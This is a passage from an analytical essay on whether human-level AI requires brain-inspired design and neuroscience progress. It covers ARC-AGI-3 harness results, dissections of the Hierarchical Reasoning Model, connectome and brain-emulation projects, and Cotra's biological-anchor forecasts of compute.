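Neither man's argument requires a brain-like structure. A programmer could write Marcus's machinery as ordinary code, and Marcus has long favoured combining neural networks with symbolic programs, which look even less like a brain. A system could also learn these notions from data, which would support both Chollet's claim that a learner needs them and Sutton's claim that nobody has to build them in.

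### What Zador thought was out of reach

Zador wrote in 2019 that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense. He also said that nobody could make a machine that could build a nest, stalk prey or load a dishwasher, and that just scaling up current methods seemed unlikely to produce these abilities.

He has turned out to be wrong about language. Even small models now handle tests that a four-year-old could not attempt. *Mimir* (Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 1.78 billion parameters that gets 82 per cent on Winogrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to when grammar alone can't settle it, and 84 per cent on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a description. Adults score about 95 per cent on both. These are narrow tests of common sense, and a four-year-old knows many things about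 water, stairs and other people that neither covers, but "cannot approach" is no longer an accurate description of the gap.

In mathematics, comparing AI with a small child has become pointless. OpenAI says in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its model GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem in graph theory that had been open since the 1970s. This is the company's own claim, but mathematicians can check a proof without knowing anything about the machine that found it.

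Abstract puzzles are a better test of Zador's argument, because they are meant to measure how well a system copes with something new. In 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs Chollet's tests, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for OpenAI's newest flagship model, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

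The difference comes from the "harness", the software that connects the model to the game. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and compresses long histories so that they still fit. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

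| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did far better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with maximum reasoning and only its notes, so what it could remember evidently mattered more than how long it reasoned. The Standard figure is the right one for comparing models from different companies. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, because Sol got its score in the Standard harness. For comparing Astra with people, the adapter seems at least as fair as the Standard harness, since a human player doesn't forget each thought after making a move.

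ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing many more actions than people. It tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who finished. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. In a different game, the curiosity-driven program that Dubey and colleagues tested in 2018 needed hundreds of times as many actions as people. Astra is not inefficient in that sense, although it had an enormous amount of training before it saw its first level.

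The games assume only the basic kinds of knowledge on Chollet's list. OpenAI discloses little about how it builds its recent models, but the GPT series is based on the transformer, which has no inborn notion of objects or goals. Astra most likely learned these notions in training, which favours Sutton's view. ARC Prize nevertheless declines to call Astra an AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and notes that these games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

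Loading a dishwasher is harder to assess. In 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that robots running its model π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data, though not always successfully. The same year, Figure released a video of a humanoid robot loading a dishwasher, so machines can do the task at least sometimes. The video doesn't show how often the robot fails or how carefully somebody arranged the plates, and neither demonstration shows that a robot could do the job reliably in any kitchen. Both companies use transformers that learned partly from human demonstrations. Figure pairs a large, slow network that interprets the scene with a small, fast one that moves the limbs, a little like the division of labour in a brain.

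Progress has therefore come in the opposite order to the one Zador proposed. He suggested aiming first for the intelligence of a mouse, after which human intelligence might be "only a small step away". He quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought that reasoning works only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it. Language models reason without any experience of moving a body. They may get this sensorimotor knowledge indirectly, from the people who wrote their training text, but if so, a machine can benefit from an evolved body without having one.

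Zador's argument is now strongest for dexterity and for learning that lasts, but neither case shows that a brain-like structure is necessary. He said much the same about language, so his supporters need a better reason than the poor performance of current machines.

### A brain-inspired model taken apart

If brain-like structure matters, adding some of it should make a network better. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, or HRM, seemed to show exactly that. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, took three ideas from neuroscience: the cortex is a hierarchy, its higher levels work more slowly, and its connections form loops. Their network has a fast low-level module and a slow high-level one, and it handles a puzzle as follows:

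1. The low-level module updates its state several times, using the puzzle, its own last state and the current high-level state.
2. The high-level module then updates once, using the result.
3. After a few such cycles, an output layer reads an answer from the high-level state.
4. The whole pass starts again from the states it has reached, up to 16 times, and so refines the answer.

Each of the two modules has four layers. In the main experiments, each pass had two cycles, and each cycle had two low-level updates and one high-level update. With up to 16 passes per puzzle, the eight-layer network could apply 4 × 3 × 2 × 16 = 384 layers of processing.

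Backpropagation through all those steps would require the network to store its whole history, which Wang and colleagues consider biologically implausible. They corrected only the last update of each module and treated everything earlier as fixed.

HRM has 27 million parameters and was trained on about 1,000 tasks. It scored 40.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, the original set of Chollet's puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. OpenAI's far larger o3-mini-high scored 34.5 per cent. Many people took HRM's result as a success for brain-inspired design.

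ARC Prize then tested HRM on hidden puzzles and removed or replaced its parts one by one. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32 per cent on the hidden version of ARC-AGI-1, which is impressive for its size, and 2 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. When the researchers replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the procedure, the transformer scored within about five percentage points of HRM without any tuning. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of that difference.

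The repeated refinement mattered much more. Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes doubled it. Most of the benefit came from refining during training. A network trained with 16 passes did over 15 points better than one trained with a single pass, even when both used only one pass during testing.

HRM's reputation for learning from few examples also needs qualifying. Its training set included the worked examples from the test puzzles, though not the answers. When trained on those examples alone, it still scored 31 per cent, compared with 41 per cent in ARC Prize's account of the original result. Each puzzle also had an identification code, and HRM couldn't attempt a puzzle whose code it had not seen in training, which weakens the case that it is a general learner.

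Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) reached similar conclusions in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*. They removed the slow module, doubled the layers in the fast one, and got similar or slightly better results on Sudoku in less than half the training time. They work at an MIT centre that studies brains, minds and machines, so they had no obvious reason to dislike brain-like designs.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, dropped the biological reasoning altogether. Her Tiny Recursive Model uses one small network to update a proposed answer and a set of working notes. With 7 million parameters it got 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, against 40 and 5 per cent for HRM. She also changed one feature at a time on very hard Sudoku puzzles:

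| Model | Puzzles solved | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% | 27 million |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 87.4% | 5 million |
| With two separate networks, as in HRM | 82.4% | 10 million |
| With less recursion | 73.7% | 5 million |
| With HRM's shortened backpropagation | 56.5% | 5 million |

Restoring the feature that Wang and colleagues defended as more biologically plausible lowered her model's score by 31 points, the largest drop in her table and nearly all of her model's advantage. Her model has weaknesses too. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) trace part of its ARC score to voting among its answers to many altered copies of each puzzle.

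The two modules don't even keep the roles of planner and worker. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, interfered with HRM's internal states while it was solving puzzles. The developing solution was mainly in the high-level state for Sudoku, but mainly in the low-level state for mazes. Replacing the low-level state with one from another maze cut the share of valid routes by 43 to 56 percentage points from the fifth pass onwards. A transformer with a single repeated state solved slightly more Sudoku puzzles than HRM. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) reports that HRM tends to settle on the first stable answer it reaches, right or wrong.

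So these tests supported looping but mostly not hierarchy. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) reaches the same conclusion. Brains do contain loops, but engineers also had other reasons to use them. The Universal Transformer of 2018 already applied the same layers repeatedly and learned when to stop. A chatbot that writes out its reasoning and then reads it back uses another kind of loop, even though a transformer has no recurrent connections.

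The HRM design has since been extended to a language model, Mimir, whose common-sense scores appear above. Mimir averages 77.8 per cent on seven English tests, about level with the 77.1 per cent of Qwen 3.5, an ordinary model with 9 billion parameters. That is a remarkable result for a model of Mimir's size, but the two models were trained on different data, so the comparison can't show how much the design contributed. An earlier version of Mimir with the same design averaged only 69.0 per cent. Between the two versions, Schneider-Kamp and colleagues improved and enlarged the training data and extended backpropagation from the last five steps to all eight, a move away from the brain-like shortcut.

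### Spikes and cortical columns

Spiking networks imitate the brain at the level of individual neurons. Their accuracy on the ImageNet image-recognition test passed 80 per cent in 2024, with a transformer rebuilt from spiking units. In 2025 researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences described SpikingBrain, a family of language models with spike-like activity. They started the smaller one from Qwen2.5, an existing open transformer, and reported results roughly comparable with those of other open models, using much less computation on very long texts. Such work suggests that spikes may make AI more efficient to run, but it doesn't show that they add an ability. The best results came from building the transformer, an engineers' design, into the spiking network.

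The Thousand Brains Project has a more interesting result, though on a much smaller problem. Its system, Monty, is based on the idea that the cortex consists of many similar columns, each of which learns models of whole objects by combining sensory input with the sensor's location. In 2025 Leadholm, Clay and colleagues tested it on 77 simulated household objects. Monty learned them from few views, recognised them in new positions and added new ones without forgetting the old, all with far less computation than a vision transformer. Large networks are bad at learning without forgetting, so it is sensible to look to the brain for help with this. But recognising a mug on its own in empty space is far simpler than general intelligence, and many promising methods have failed at larger scales.

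A newer company, Flapping Airplanes, takes its name from the old flight analogy and aims to train models on much less data. For a result from such a company to support the claim that human-level AI strictly requires a brain-like design, researchers would have to test the system's components separately, as they did with HRM, and show that ordinary networks can't do the same thing with similar resources.

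### What current AI owes to neuroscience

Zador's other evidence is historical. Artificial networks began as simplified models of neurons, and convolution came from studies of the visual cortex. Reinforcement learning, which trained the Go program AlphaGo Zero and now helps train chatbots to reason, drew on the study of animal learning. The rule in the spider example, which changes a prediction by a fraction of its error, is essentially one that psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972 to explain conditioning. In the 1980s Sutton and Andrew Barto extended the idea to predictions that an animal or program keeps revising before the outcome arrives. Neuroscientists later found that some dopamine neurons behave much like the error in this theory, so AI has also informed neuroscience.

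The transformer owes the brain much less. Its central operation gives every token three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the network compares its query with every available token's key, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. With only two tokens, and scores of 2 and 0, the weights are

e² / (e² + e⁰) = 0.88 and e⁰ / (e² + e⁰) = 0.12

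so the updated token draws mostly on the first.

Engineers call this "attention", but the operation came from machine translation. In 2014 Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio wanted a network that could look back at the relevant words of a long sentence instead of squeezing the whole sentence into one list of numbers. Three years later, Vaswani and colleagues at Google kept the attention but removed the recurrent connections. These had forced the network to process words one after another, which wasted the ability of graphics chips to do many calculations at once. They justified the new design, the transformer, by its translation scores and training speed, not by neuroscience. Removing recurrence was a deliberate change that made the most successful design of the past decade less like a brain in one respect. Most of the brain-like features that remain in the transformer are shared by every other artificial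 network.

Researchers have since found similarities that nobody planned. In 2020 Ramsauer and colleagues showed that attention is mathematically equivalent to one step of memory retrieval in a modern version of the Hopfield network, a model of associative memory from the 1980s. Whittington and colleagues then connected a modified transformer with models of the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory and navigation. These findings leave open a weaker form of Zador's claim, that any design good enough to match people will share some of the brain's computations. That may well be true, but engineers could build such a design without studying the brain.

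## Whether capable AI can arrive before neuroscience explains the brain

Even if human-level AI has to share some of the brain's computations, engineers might build it long before anyone explains the brain. "Explaining the brain" can refer to three projects. One is to understand its principles, such as which learning rules it uses and what each area learns to do. Another is to model its activity accurately enough to predict how neurons will respond to a new picture. The most ambitious is to copy a particular brain into software, which researchers call whole-brain emulation.

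Success at one project doesn't guarantee success at the others. A network can predict neurons' responses without anyone knowing why they respond that way. Somebody might discover the cortex's learning rule without knowing what any particular neuron does. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish a simulation, which matches what a system does, from an emulation, which does so by reproducing the system's internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

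### Building before explaining

AI researchers may not have to wait for any of these projects, partly because they can test ideas much faster than neuroscientists can. To test whether HRM's two modules mattered, ARC Prize replaced them and retrained the network. Neuroscientists do something similar with real brains, as in the rewired ferret experiments, but each experiment takes months and changes only one or two things.

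Engineers also need only a way of learning, not a description of everything a brain has learned. Marblestone made this point to Patel, citing an argument by Konrad Kording and Tim Lillicrap. A trained network may contain patterns too complicated for anyone to describe, but its architecture, learning rule, objective, starting weights and training data fully specify how to produce it. Marblestone wants to describe the brain in the same terms. Companies already build language models whose inner workings nobody can fully explain.

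Search requires even less insight. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to configure a chip to tell two tones apart. The winning circuit used only 37 logic gates and seemed to exploit stray electrical effects, since it ran differently on supposedly identical chips. Thompson had a working circuit before he could explain it. Natural selection produced brains in the same way, though it took hundreds of millions of years. An engineer's search is practical only if each candidate takes few resources to test.

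In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes also uses Thompson's circuit. He says that if 37 gates can be so hard to understand, brains probably contain many mechanisms that people will never fully explain. But he argues that anything useful a circuit does must exploit some regularity in the animal's world, so people can understand that function and write ordinary code for it. He concludes that the key principles of human intelligence will be much easier to understand than the nervous system of a microscopic worm. Researchers know what human intelligence does, such as holding conversations and inventing things. But an odd feature of a worm's neuron could be a side effect, or it could help in a situation that arises once every five generations, and biologists have no easy way to tell which.

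His claim seems too strong when applied to what a brain learns. Language models have many useful abilities that nobody can yet rewrite as ordinary code, although each of these abilities presumably depends on some regularity. The claim is more plausible for learning algorithms, which are the main case his argument needs.

Byrnes expects people to build AGI from the neocortex's high-level algorithms, perhaps within a few decades, but he thinks a complete account of the brain could take centuries. His argument therefore supports both brain-inspired AI and the view that AI can arrive before neuroscience explains the brain. These positions are compatible because the first is about which designs will work, and the second is about how much researchers have to know before they can build one. They conflict only if AI needs something that engineers can't find by trial and error and that neuroscientists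 can't extract from the brain without explaining most of it first.

### Forty years with a worm's wiring diagram

A connectome is a map of the neurons in all or part of a brain and the connections between them. John White and colleagues published the first connectome of a whole nervous system, that of the worm *C. elegans*, in 1986. The work took about 15 years, much of it spent tracing neurons by hand with coloured pens on printed microscope images.

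Researchers still can't reproduce the worm's full behaviour from its 302 neurons. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, has a simulated worm that crawls but doesn't yet find food by smell, seek out a preferred temperature or learn, all of which real worms do. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, senses its surroundings and moves in a realistic zigzag. Zanichelli and colleagues rated simulations of various animals on ten features, and none scored highly on all of them.

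There is no convincing digital worm, partly because nobody has recorded all the worm's neurons at work. The best recordings capture about half of them, for minutes at a time. Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, gives one reason in his essay *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). A crawling worm's head swings almost twice its own width every second, which makes individual neurons hard to follow. Recordings of larval zebrafish, which have far more neurons, cover about 80 per cent of the brain. The lack of a digital worm is therefore weaker evidence against emulating larger animals than it appears.

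The wiring diagram also omits some of the signals between neurons. In 2023 Randi and colleagues measured over 23,000 pairs of worm neurons by activating neurons with light and watching how the others responded. Signals often flowed differently from what the diagram predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with.

### What a wiring map leaves open

Two neurons are enough to show why connections alone don't determine behaviour. Suppose neuron A connects to neuron B, and B connects back to A. Let a and b be their activity above or below a resting level, and let v and w be the strengths of the two connections. At each step,

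new a = v × b

new b = w × a

so every two steps multiply both activities by v × w. If v and w are both 0.5, activity falls to a quarter every two steps and soon dies away. If both are 1, activity continues indefinitely, so the circuit can hold a memory. If v is 1 and w is −1, activity changes sign every two steps, and the circuit produces a rhythm. All three circuits have the same wiring diagram.

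Electron microscope images give some clues to v and w. Larger synapses tend to be stronger, and software can often infer from a synapse's appearance whether it excites or inhibits. But the images reveal little about the receptors and ion channels that determine how a cell responds. Chemicals called neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, can also change the effective values of v and w while the wiring stays the same. In principle, one circuit could hold a memory when an animal is hungry and produce a rhythm after it has eaten. This is one reason biologists still struggle to understand the thirty neurons of the crustacean ganglion.

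A learning rule is even harder to infer, because a map shows the connections at one moment, while the rule describes how they change. In the spider example, two flinches raised a connection from 0 to 0.75, since each corrected half of the remaining error. A rule that corrected three quarters of the error would have reached 0.75 after one flinch. Someone who saw only the final strength could not tell which rule had produced it.

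### The fly that Eon said it had uploaded

An adult fruit fly has hundreds of times as many neurons as a worm. Virtual Fly Brain's *The history of fruit fly connectomics at Janelia* (2026) reports that one team started mapping the fly's nervous system in 2008, published a map of part of the brain in 2020 and finished mapping the brain and nerve cord in 2025. A separate group, the FlyWire Consortium, published a map of a complete brain in October 2024, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses.

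The wiring predicted a good deal. In 2024 Shiu and colleagues converted the FlyWire map into a network of simple model neurons, each of which adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge and fires at a threshold. When they activated the sugar-sensing neurons, the model predicted which other neurons would respond, and it identified pathways for feeding and grooming. The model did not include hormones, hunger or learning.

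In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected this model to a virtual fly body. Its video showed the fly walking towards food, stopping to groom and then eating, and its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The system repeats four steps:

1. Virtual sugar or dust activates particular sensory neurons.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The activity of a few hand-picked neurons selects commands such as walk, turn, groom or feed.
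4. Controllers that already know how to make those movements drive the body, which changes what the fly senses.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) acknowledges most of the limitations. The visual activity in the video was "somewhat decorative", the team chose some links between brain and body by hand, and the model largely lacks learning and hormonal changes. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objects that much the same video could have come from a short script that made the body groom when dusty, feed when it touched sugar and otherwise walk. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the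 model was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues responded with a deliberately absurd model in *The digital sphinx*. They gave a virtual fly the wiring of a worm and trained an artificial network to convert the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the fly walked. Lifelike movement is therefore poor evidence of an accurate brain model when a trained network sits between the brain and the legs.

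The expert reviewers largely accepted this warning but wanted better controls. Brunton's team had said that a randomly connected network would do just as well, and the reviewers asked them to test this claim. One also pointed out that worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so the worm's circuits might have supplied a rhythm useful for walking.

Researchers can also use a connectome as an inductive bias without claiming to copy an animal. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the fly's wiring as the fixed structure of an artificial network and trained it to control a fly's body. To show that evolved wiring helps, researchers have to compare such a network with networks of the same size with shuffled connections.

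### A cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex

The largest detailed map of mammalian visual cortex comes from the MICrONS project, which published its main results in 2025. The map covers one cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain, about 0.2 per cent of the whole, and includes roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software detected the synapses, and people have so far checked only a small fraction of the neurons. The researchers had also recorded the activity of many of the same neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they can compare what a cell responds to with what it connects to.

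Andreas Tolias and colleagues used recordings from several mice to train a "digital twin", an artificial network that predicts how neurons in visual cortex will respond to a video. The twin needed relatively little data to adapt to a new mouse, and it predicted responses to kinds of images absent from its training, such as moving dots. Researchers can also show it far more pictures than they could show a mouse. This is an advance in modelling neural activity, but the twin is itself a trained network, and researchers still need to explain how it works.

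The twin has already helped researchers find a principle of wiring. In a companion study, they combined it with the MICrONS map and found that neurons with similar preferences connect more than their positions alone would explain. A Hebbian rule would produce this pattern. But the researchers saw a similar pattern in artificial recurrent networks they had trained to classify images, so the pattern isn't enough to tell which learning rule the brain uses.

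Mapping the whole mouse brain would cost much more. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for people to correct tracing errors, with the work taking up to 17 years. Schons reports that PATHFINDER, a tracing program from Google, cuts the human checking about 80-fold. If that held for a whole mouse brain, checking would cost roughly $90 million to $260 million, and adding Wellcome's imaging estimate would bring the total to about $290 million to $560 million. Schons thinks cheaper microscopy could reduce this to $100 million over about five years, though elsewhere in his essay he puts a first map in the low hundreds of millions.

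He extrapolates that a first human connectome would cost about $100 billion. His optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s, and he says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. Computing power is not the main obstacle. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, at 1/120 of the brain's speed. They had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells.

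### The case for mapping brains first

Marblestone sees a map of the brain as a large set of constraints on theories of learning, and doesn't claim that it would explain the brain by itself. Neuroscientists don't know, for example, whether prefrontal cortex connects to auditory areas the same way it connects to visual ones, or how many broad types of training signal the steering subsystem sends out. Experiments could answer such questions one at a time, but a good map would answer many of them together. It could also show the molecules at each synapse, because newer methods swell the tissue and image it with ordinary light, which lets researchers stain it for particular proteins.

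He would map a whole mouse brain and the human steering subsystem. He would also map the brains of several other mammals to look for inherited objectives. He puts the cost at hundreds of millions to a few billion dollars. A map of the fly's nervous system has already revealed something about its architecture. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, published in *Nature* in June 2026, reports that the neurons that control each part of the fly's body receive their main sensory influence from that same part. Much of the control happens in local loops, which longer connections coordinate.

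In 2023, Zador, Marblestone and 25 other researchers proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to behave like its living counterpart. They also called for more basic neuroscience and more people trained in both neuroscience and AI. They expected animals' ways of moving and sensing to be the most useful to copy.

Marblestone also sees a use for brain data that requires no new theory. An engineer could train an image classifier to predict a person's brain activity as well as the label, such as "cat", in the hope that it would generalise more like people do. Borrowing from visual cortex has helped with at least one problem. In 2020 Joel Dapello and colleagues put a fixed model of V1 at the front of convolutional networks, which made them harder to fool with tiny, deliberate changes to a picture. Engineers evidently still had something to take from V1 beyond convolution,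 although the gain was in robustness and not in general intelligence.

The record so far makes it doubtful that AI needs to wait for such discoveries. When Patel suggested that ideas usually appear in AI before neuroscientists find them in the brain, Marblestone largely agreed, and said that convolutional networks predict visual cortex better than neuroscience's own models. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki, by contrast, thinks researchers should stop looking for AI's concepts in the brain and work out the brain's own. If he is right, neuroscientists could discover something engineers would never have thought of, but turning it into a working design would probably take a long time.

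Well-funded projects have also fallen short before. Henry Markram, who founded the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to simulate rodent brain tissue in detail, said in 2009 that a human brain could be simulated within ten years. The European Union's Human Brain Project took up related goals in 2013 with about €1 billion. According to the website of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the project produced useful tools and data, but several of its original goals proved harder to reach than expected. Marblestone's more modest plan is to collect data that researchers can use whichever theory turns out to be right.

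His case depends on timing. He told Patel that a connectome probably wouldn't matter much if transformative AI arrived within a few years. Brain maps would speed up AI only if they revealed something useful that engineers had not already discovered or found a substitute for.

### Using AI to explain the brain

AI is already speeding up neuroscience through tracing programs like PATHFINDER and models like the digital twin. In a reply to a reader of his essay, Byrnes predicted that human-level AI would come before mind uploading and could then help people work out how to do it.

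Schons expects less of a boost, because AI can't speed up every step. Wellcome's plan allowed about five years for imaging, with 20 microscopes running continuously. Even if AI eliminated the rest of the 17-year project, the imaging would still take five years, so the map would be finished only 3.4 times faster. More microscopes would shorten the imaging, but researchers would still have to prepare fragile tissue and test their models against living animals.

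AI may help neuroscience more by supplying theories to test, as Sutton and Barto's work did for dopamine neurons. If engineers built a machine that learned from as little experience as a person does, neuroscientists would have a working theory of how the brain might do it. They would then have to test whether the brain learns the same way.

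## What each view implies for the route and the timing

If human-level AI needs the priors that evolution gave people, and those priors are hard to find, its arrival depends on progress in neuroscience or on a search that takes a lot of computation. Neuroscience may be slow, since even Schons's optimistic date for a human brain emulation is the late 2040s. A search could succeed without anyone understanding the brain, but it might have to test a vast number of designs. In the discussion under *Brain inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor* (2021), Byrnes says that if the learning algorithm were too convoluted for anyone to invent by thinking, an automated search might find one that works. He adds that this algorithm could be so unlike the brain's that the brain would be a poor guide to how much computation it needs.

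If data and computation can replace evolved priors, companies can keep using current methods and forecasters can extend current trends. Those forecasts would be wrong if money or data ran short, or if the gains tapered off below human level.

If the missing piece is one compact learning principle, as Sutskever believes, trends are much less useful for predicting the date, because someone could find the principle next year or decades from now. Sutskever told Patel that current methods will "go some distance and then peter out". He estimated that a system that learns as well as a person is 5 to 20 years away, or roughly 2030 to 2045. The effects could be abrupt, because companies may already own far more computing power than the new method needs.

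### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, quantified several of these possibilities in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). TAI is transformative AI, meaning a model whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such a model wouldn't have to be able to do nearly all human cognitive work, so her target isn't quite human-level AI. For each biological comparison, or "anchor", she estimated how many FLOP it would take to train such a model with 2020 methods.

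The lifetime anchor leaves inherited structure out of the main sum. Cotra assumes that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP a second and takes a billion seconds, about 32 years, to reach its peak:

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP

She then multiplies this by about a thousand, partly because AI systems were already using far more experience than a person gets. GPT-3's training text, for instance, would take about 100 lifetimes to read. Another reason is that babies may inherit priors about faces, language and objects. Researchers would have to discover how to build these in, or the model would need extra learning to make up for them. The result is a median of 10^27 FLOP, which rose to 10^28 when she gave less probability to amounts of computation that companies could already afford.

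Under the genome anchor, evolution's essential product is a compact recipe for a good learner. The model has as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes, about 750 million, but does 10^16 FLOP for each second of experience. Training has to select for the ability to learn over years, so each training example covers between one and 32 years of simulated experience. Cotra's median estimate for training is 3 × 10^33 FLOP, enough for about two billion examples of five years each. She doubts that researchers could soon design such a recipe, because it would have to use less than a millionth as many parameters as an ordinary network that does as much computation. That is far more compression than Shuvaev and colleagues achieved.

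The evolution anchor covers the case where engineers have to repeat the whole search. Cotra assumes that our ancestors were mostly tiny, and takes 10^21 animals alive at any time, each with a nervous system that does 10^4 FLOP a second, like a nematode worm's. Over the 10^16 seconds since the first neurons, that comes to

10^21 × 10^4 × 10^16 = 10^41 FLOP

Engineers might do better than natural selection by using smaller populations and less noisy tests. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. On Cotra's figures, evolution used that much in a hundredth of a second. But the forum post *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects that 10^41 FLOP isn't a true upper limit, because simulating evolution also requires simulating the world the animals live in.

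Cotra put most weight on three further estimates, which assume a model roughly as powerful as a brain but with the parameters and data requirements of an ordinary neural network. They differ in the "horizon", the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* gives her weights as 5 per cent for the lifetime anchor, 10 per cent each for the genome and evolution anchors, and 65 per cent for the three network estimates. The last 10 per cent covers the possibility that all of them are too low. She combined these estimates with forecasts of spending, chip prices and better algorithms, and arrived at an even chance of transformative AI by about 2050. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

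### How far training has come

Training Google's language model PaLM in 2022 took more than 10^24 FLOP, the unadjusted lifetime figure. By Epoch AI's estimate, training xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times that figure. Companies now disclose little about their largest training runs. If these have kept growing at the recent rate of about 3.6-fold a year, the largest today would take around 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

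Cotra's medians assume the algorithms of 2020, and algorithms have improved since. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, reports that each FLOP has become about three times as useful every year. Over five years that is a factor of 243, which would make Grok 4's training worth about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms. The table gives each median as a multiple of Grok 4's training, before and after this adjustment:

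| Anchor | Median (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4 | Multiple after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 20 | 0.08 |
| Network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20,000 | 80 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 6 million | 25,000 |
| Network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 60 million | 250,000 |
| Network, long horizon | 10^38 | 200 billion | 800 million |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 200 trillion | 800 billion |

By this rough measure, developers have passed even the adjusted lifetime median without producing human-level AI. If 10^15 FLOP a second is about right for the brain, they evidently get less out of each operation than a brain does. A better algorithm or evolved priors could explain the difference, or the brain could be doing more computation than Cotra assumed. Passing the median doesn't refute the lifetime hypothesis, since she gave half of its probability to larger amounts of computation.

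Another of Cotra's arguments against the lifetime anchor was that if so little computation were enough, some company would already have built a transformative model and made a fortune. In *Brain inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor*, Byrnes replies that nobody can use an algorithm that doesn't exist yet. That is a fair defence of his view, but it also means that failures with today's algorithms can't count as evidence against it.

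Many forecasters now think her date is too late, mostly because she underestimated how fast the combined effect of more computation and better algorithms would grow. Astral Codex Ten reports that she expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the error was in her estimate for algorithms, which relied mainly on a study of image classifiers.

The difference matters a great deal over a decade. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and the medium-horizon median is 10^11 times as much. Closing that gap takes

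log(10^11) / log(3.6) = 20 years

at the rate she expected, but only 11 years at 10.7-fold, so the date moves from 2040 to 2031. Cotra's own date was later still because she expected growth in spending to slow after 2025. When John Crox put the newer figures into a successor to her model, it gave 2030. Alexander notes that this matches current expectations, but that isn't a test of the anchors, because nobody knows yet how much computation the job takes.

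### What evolution's success can show

The evolution anchor depends on an older argument: evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight and can also imitate evolution's search on a computer, should be able to produce it too. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this argument in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012).

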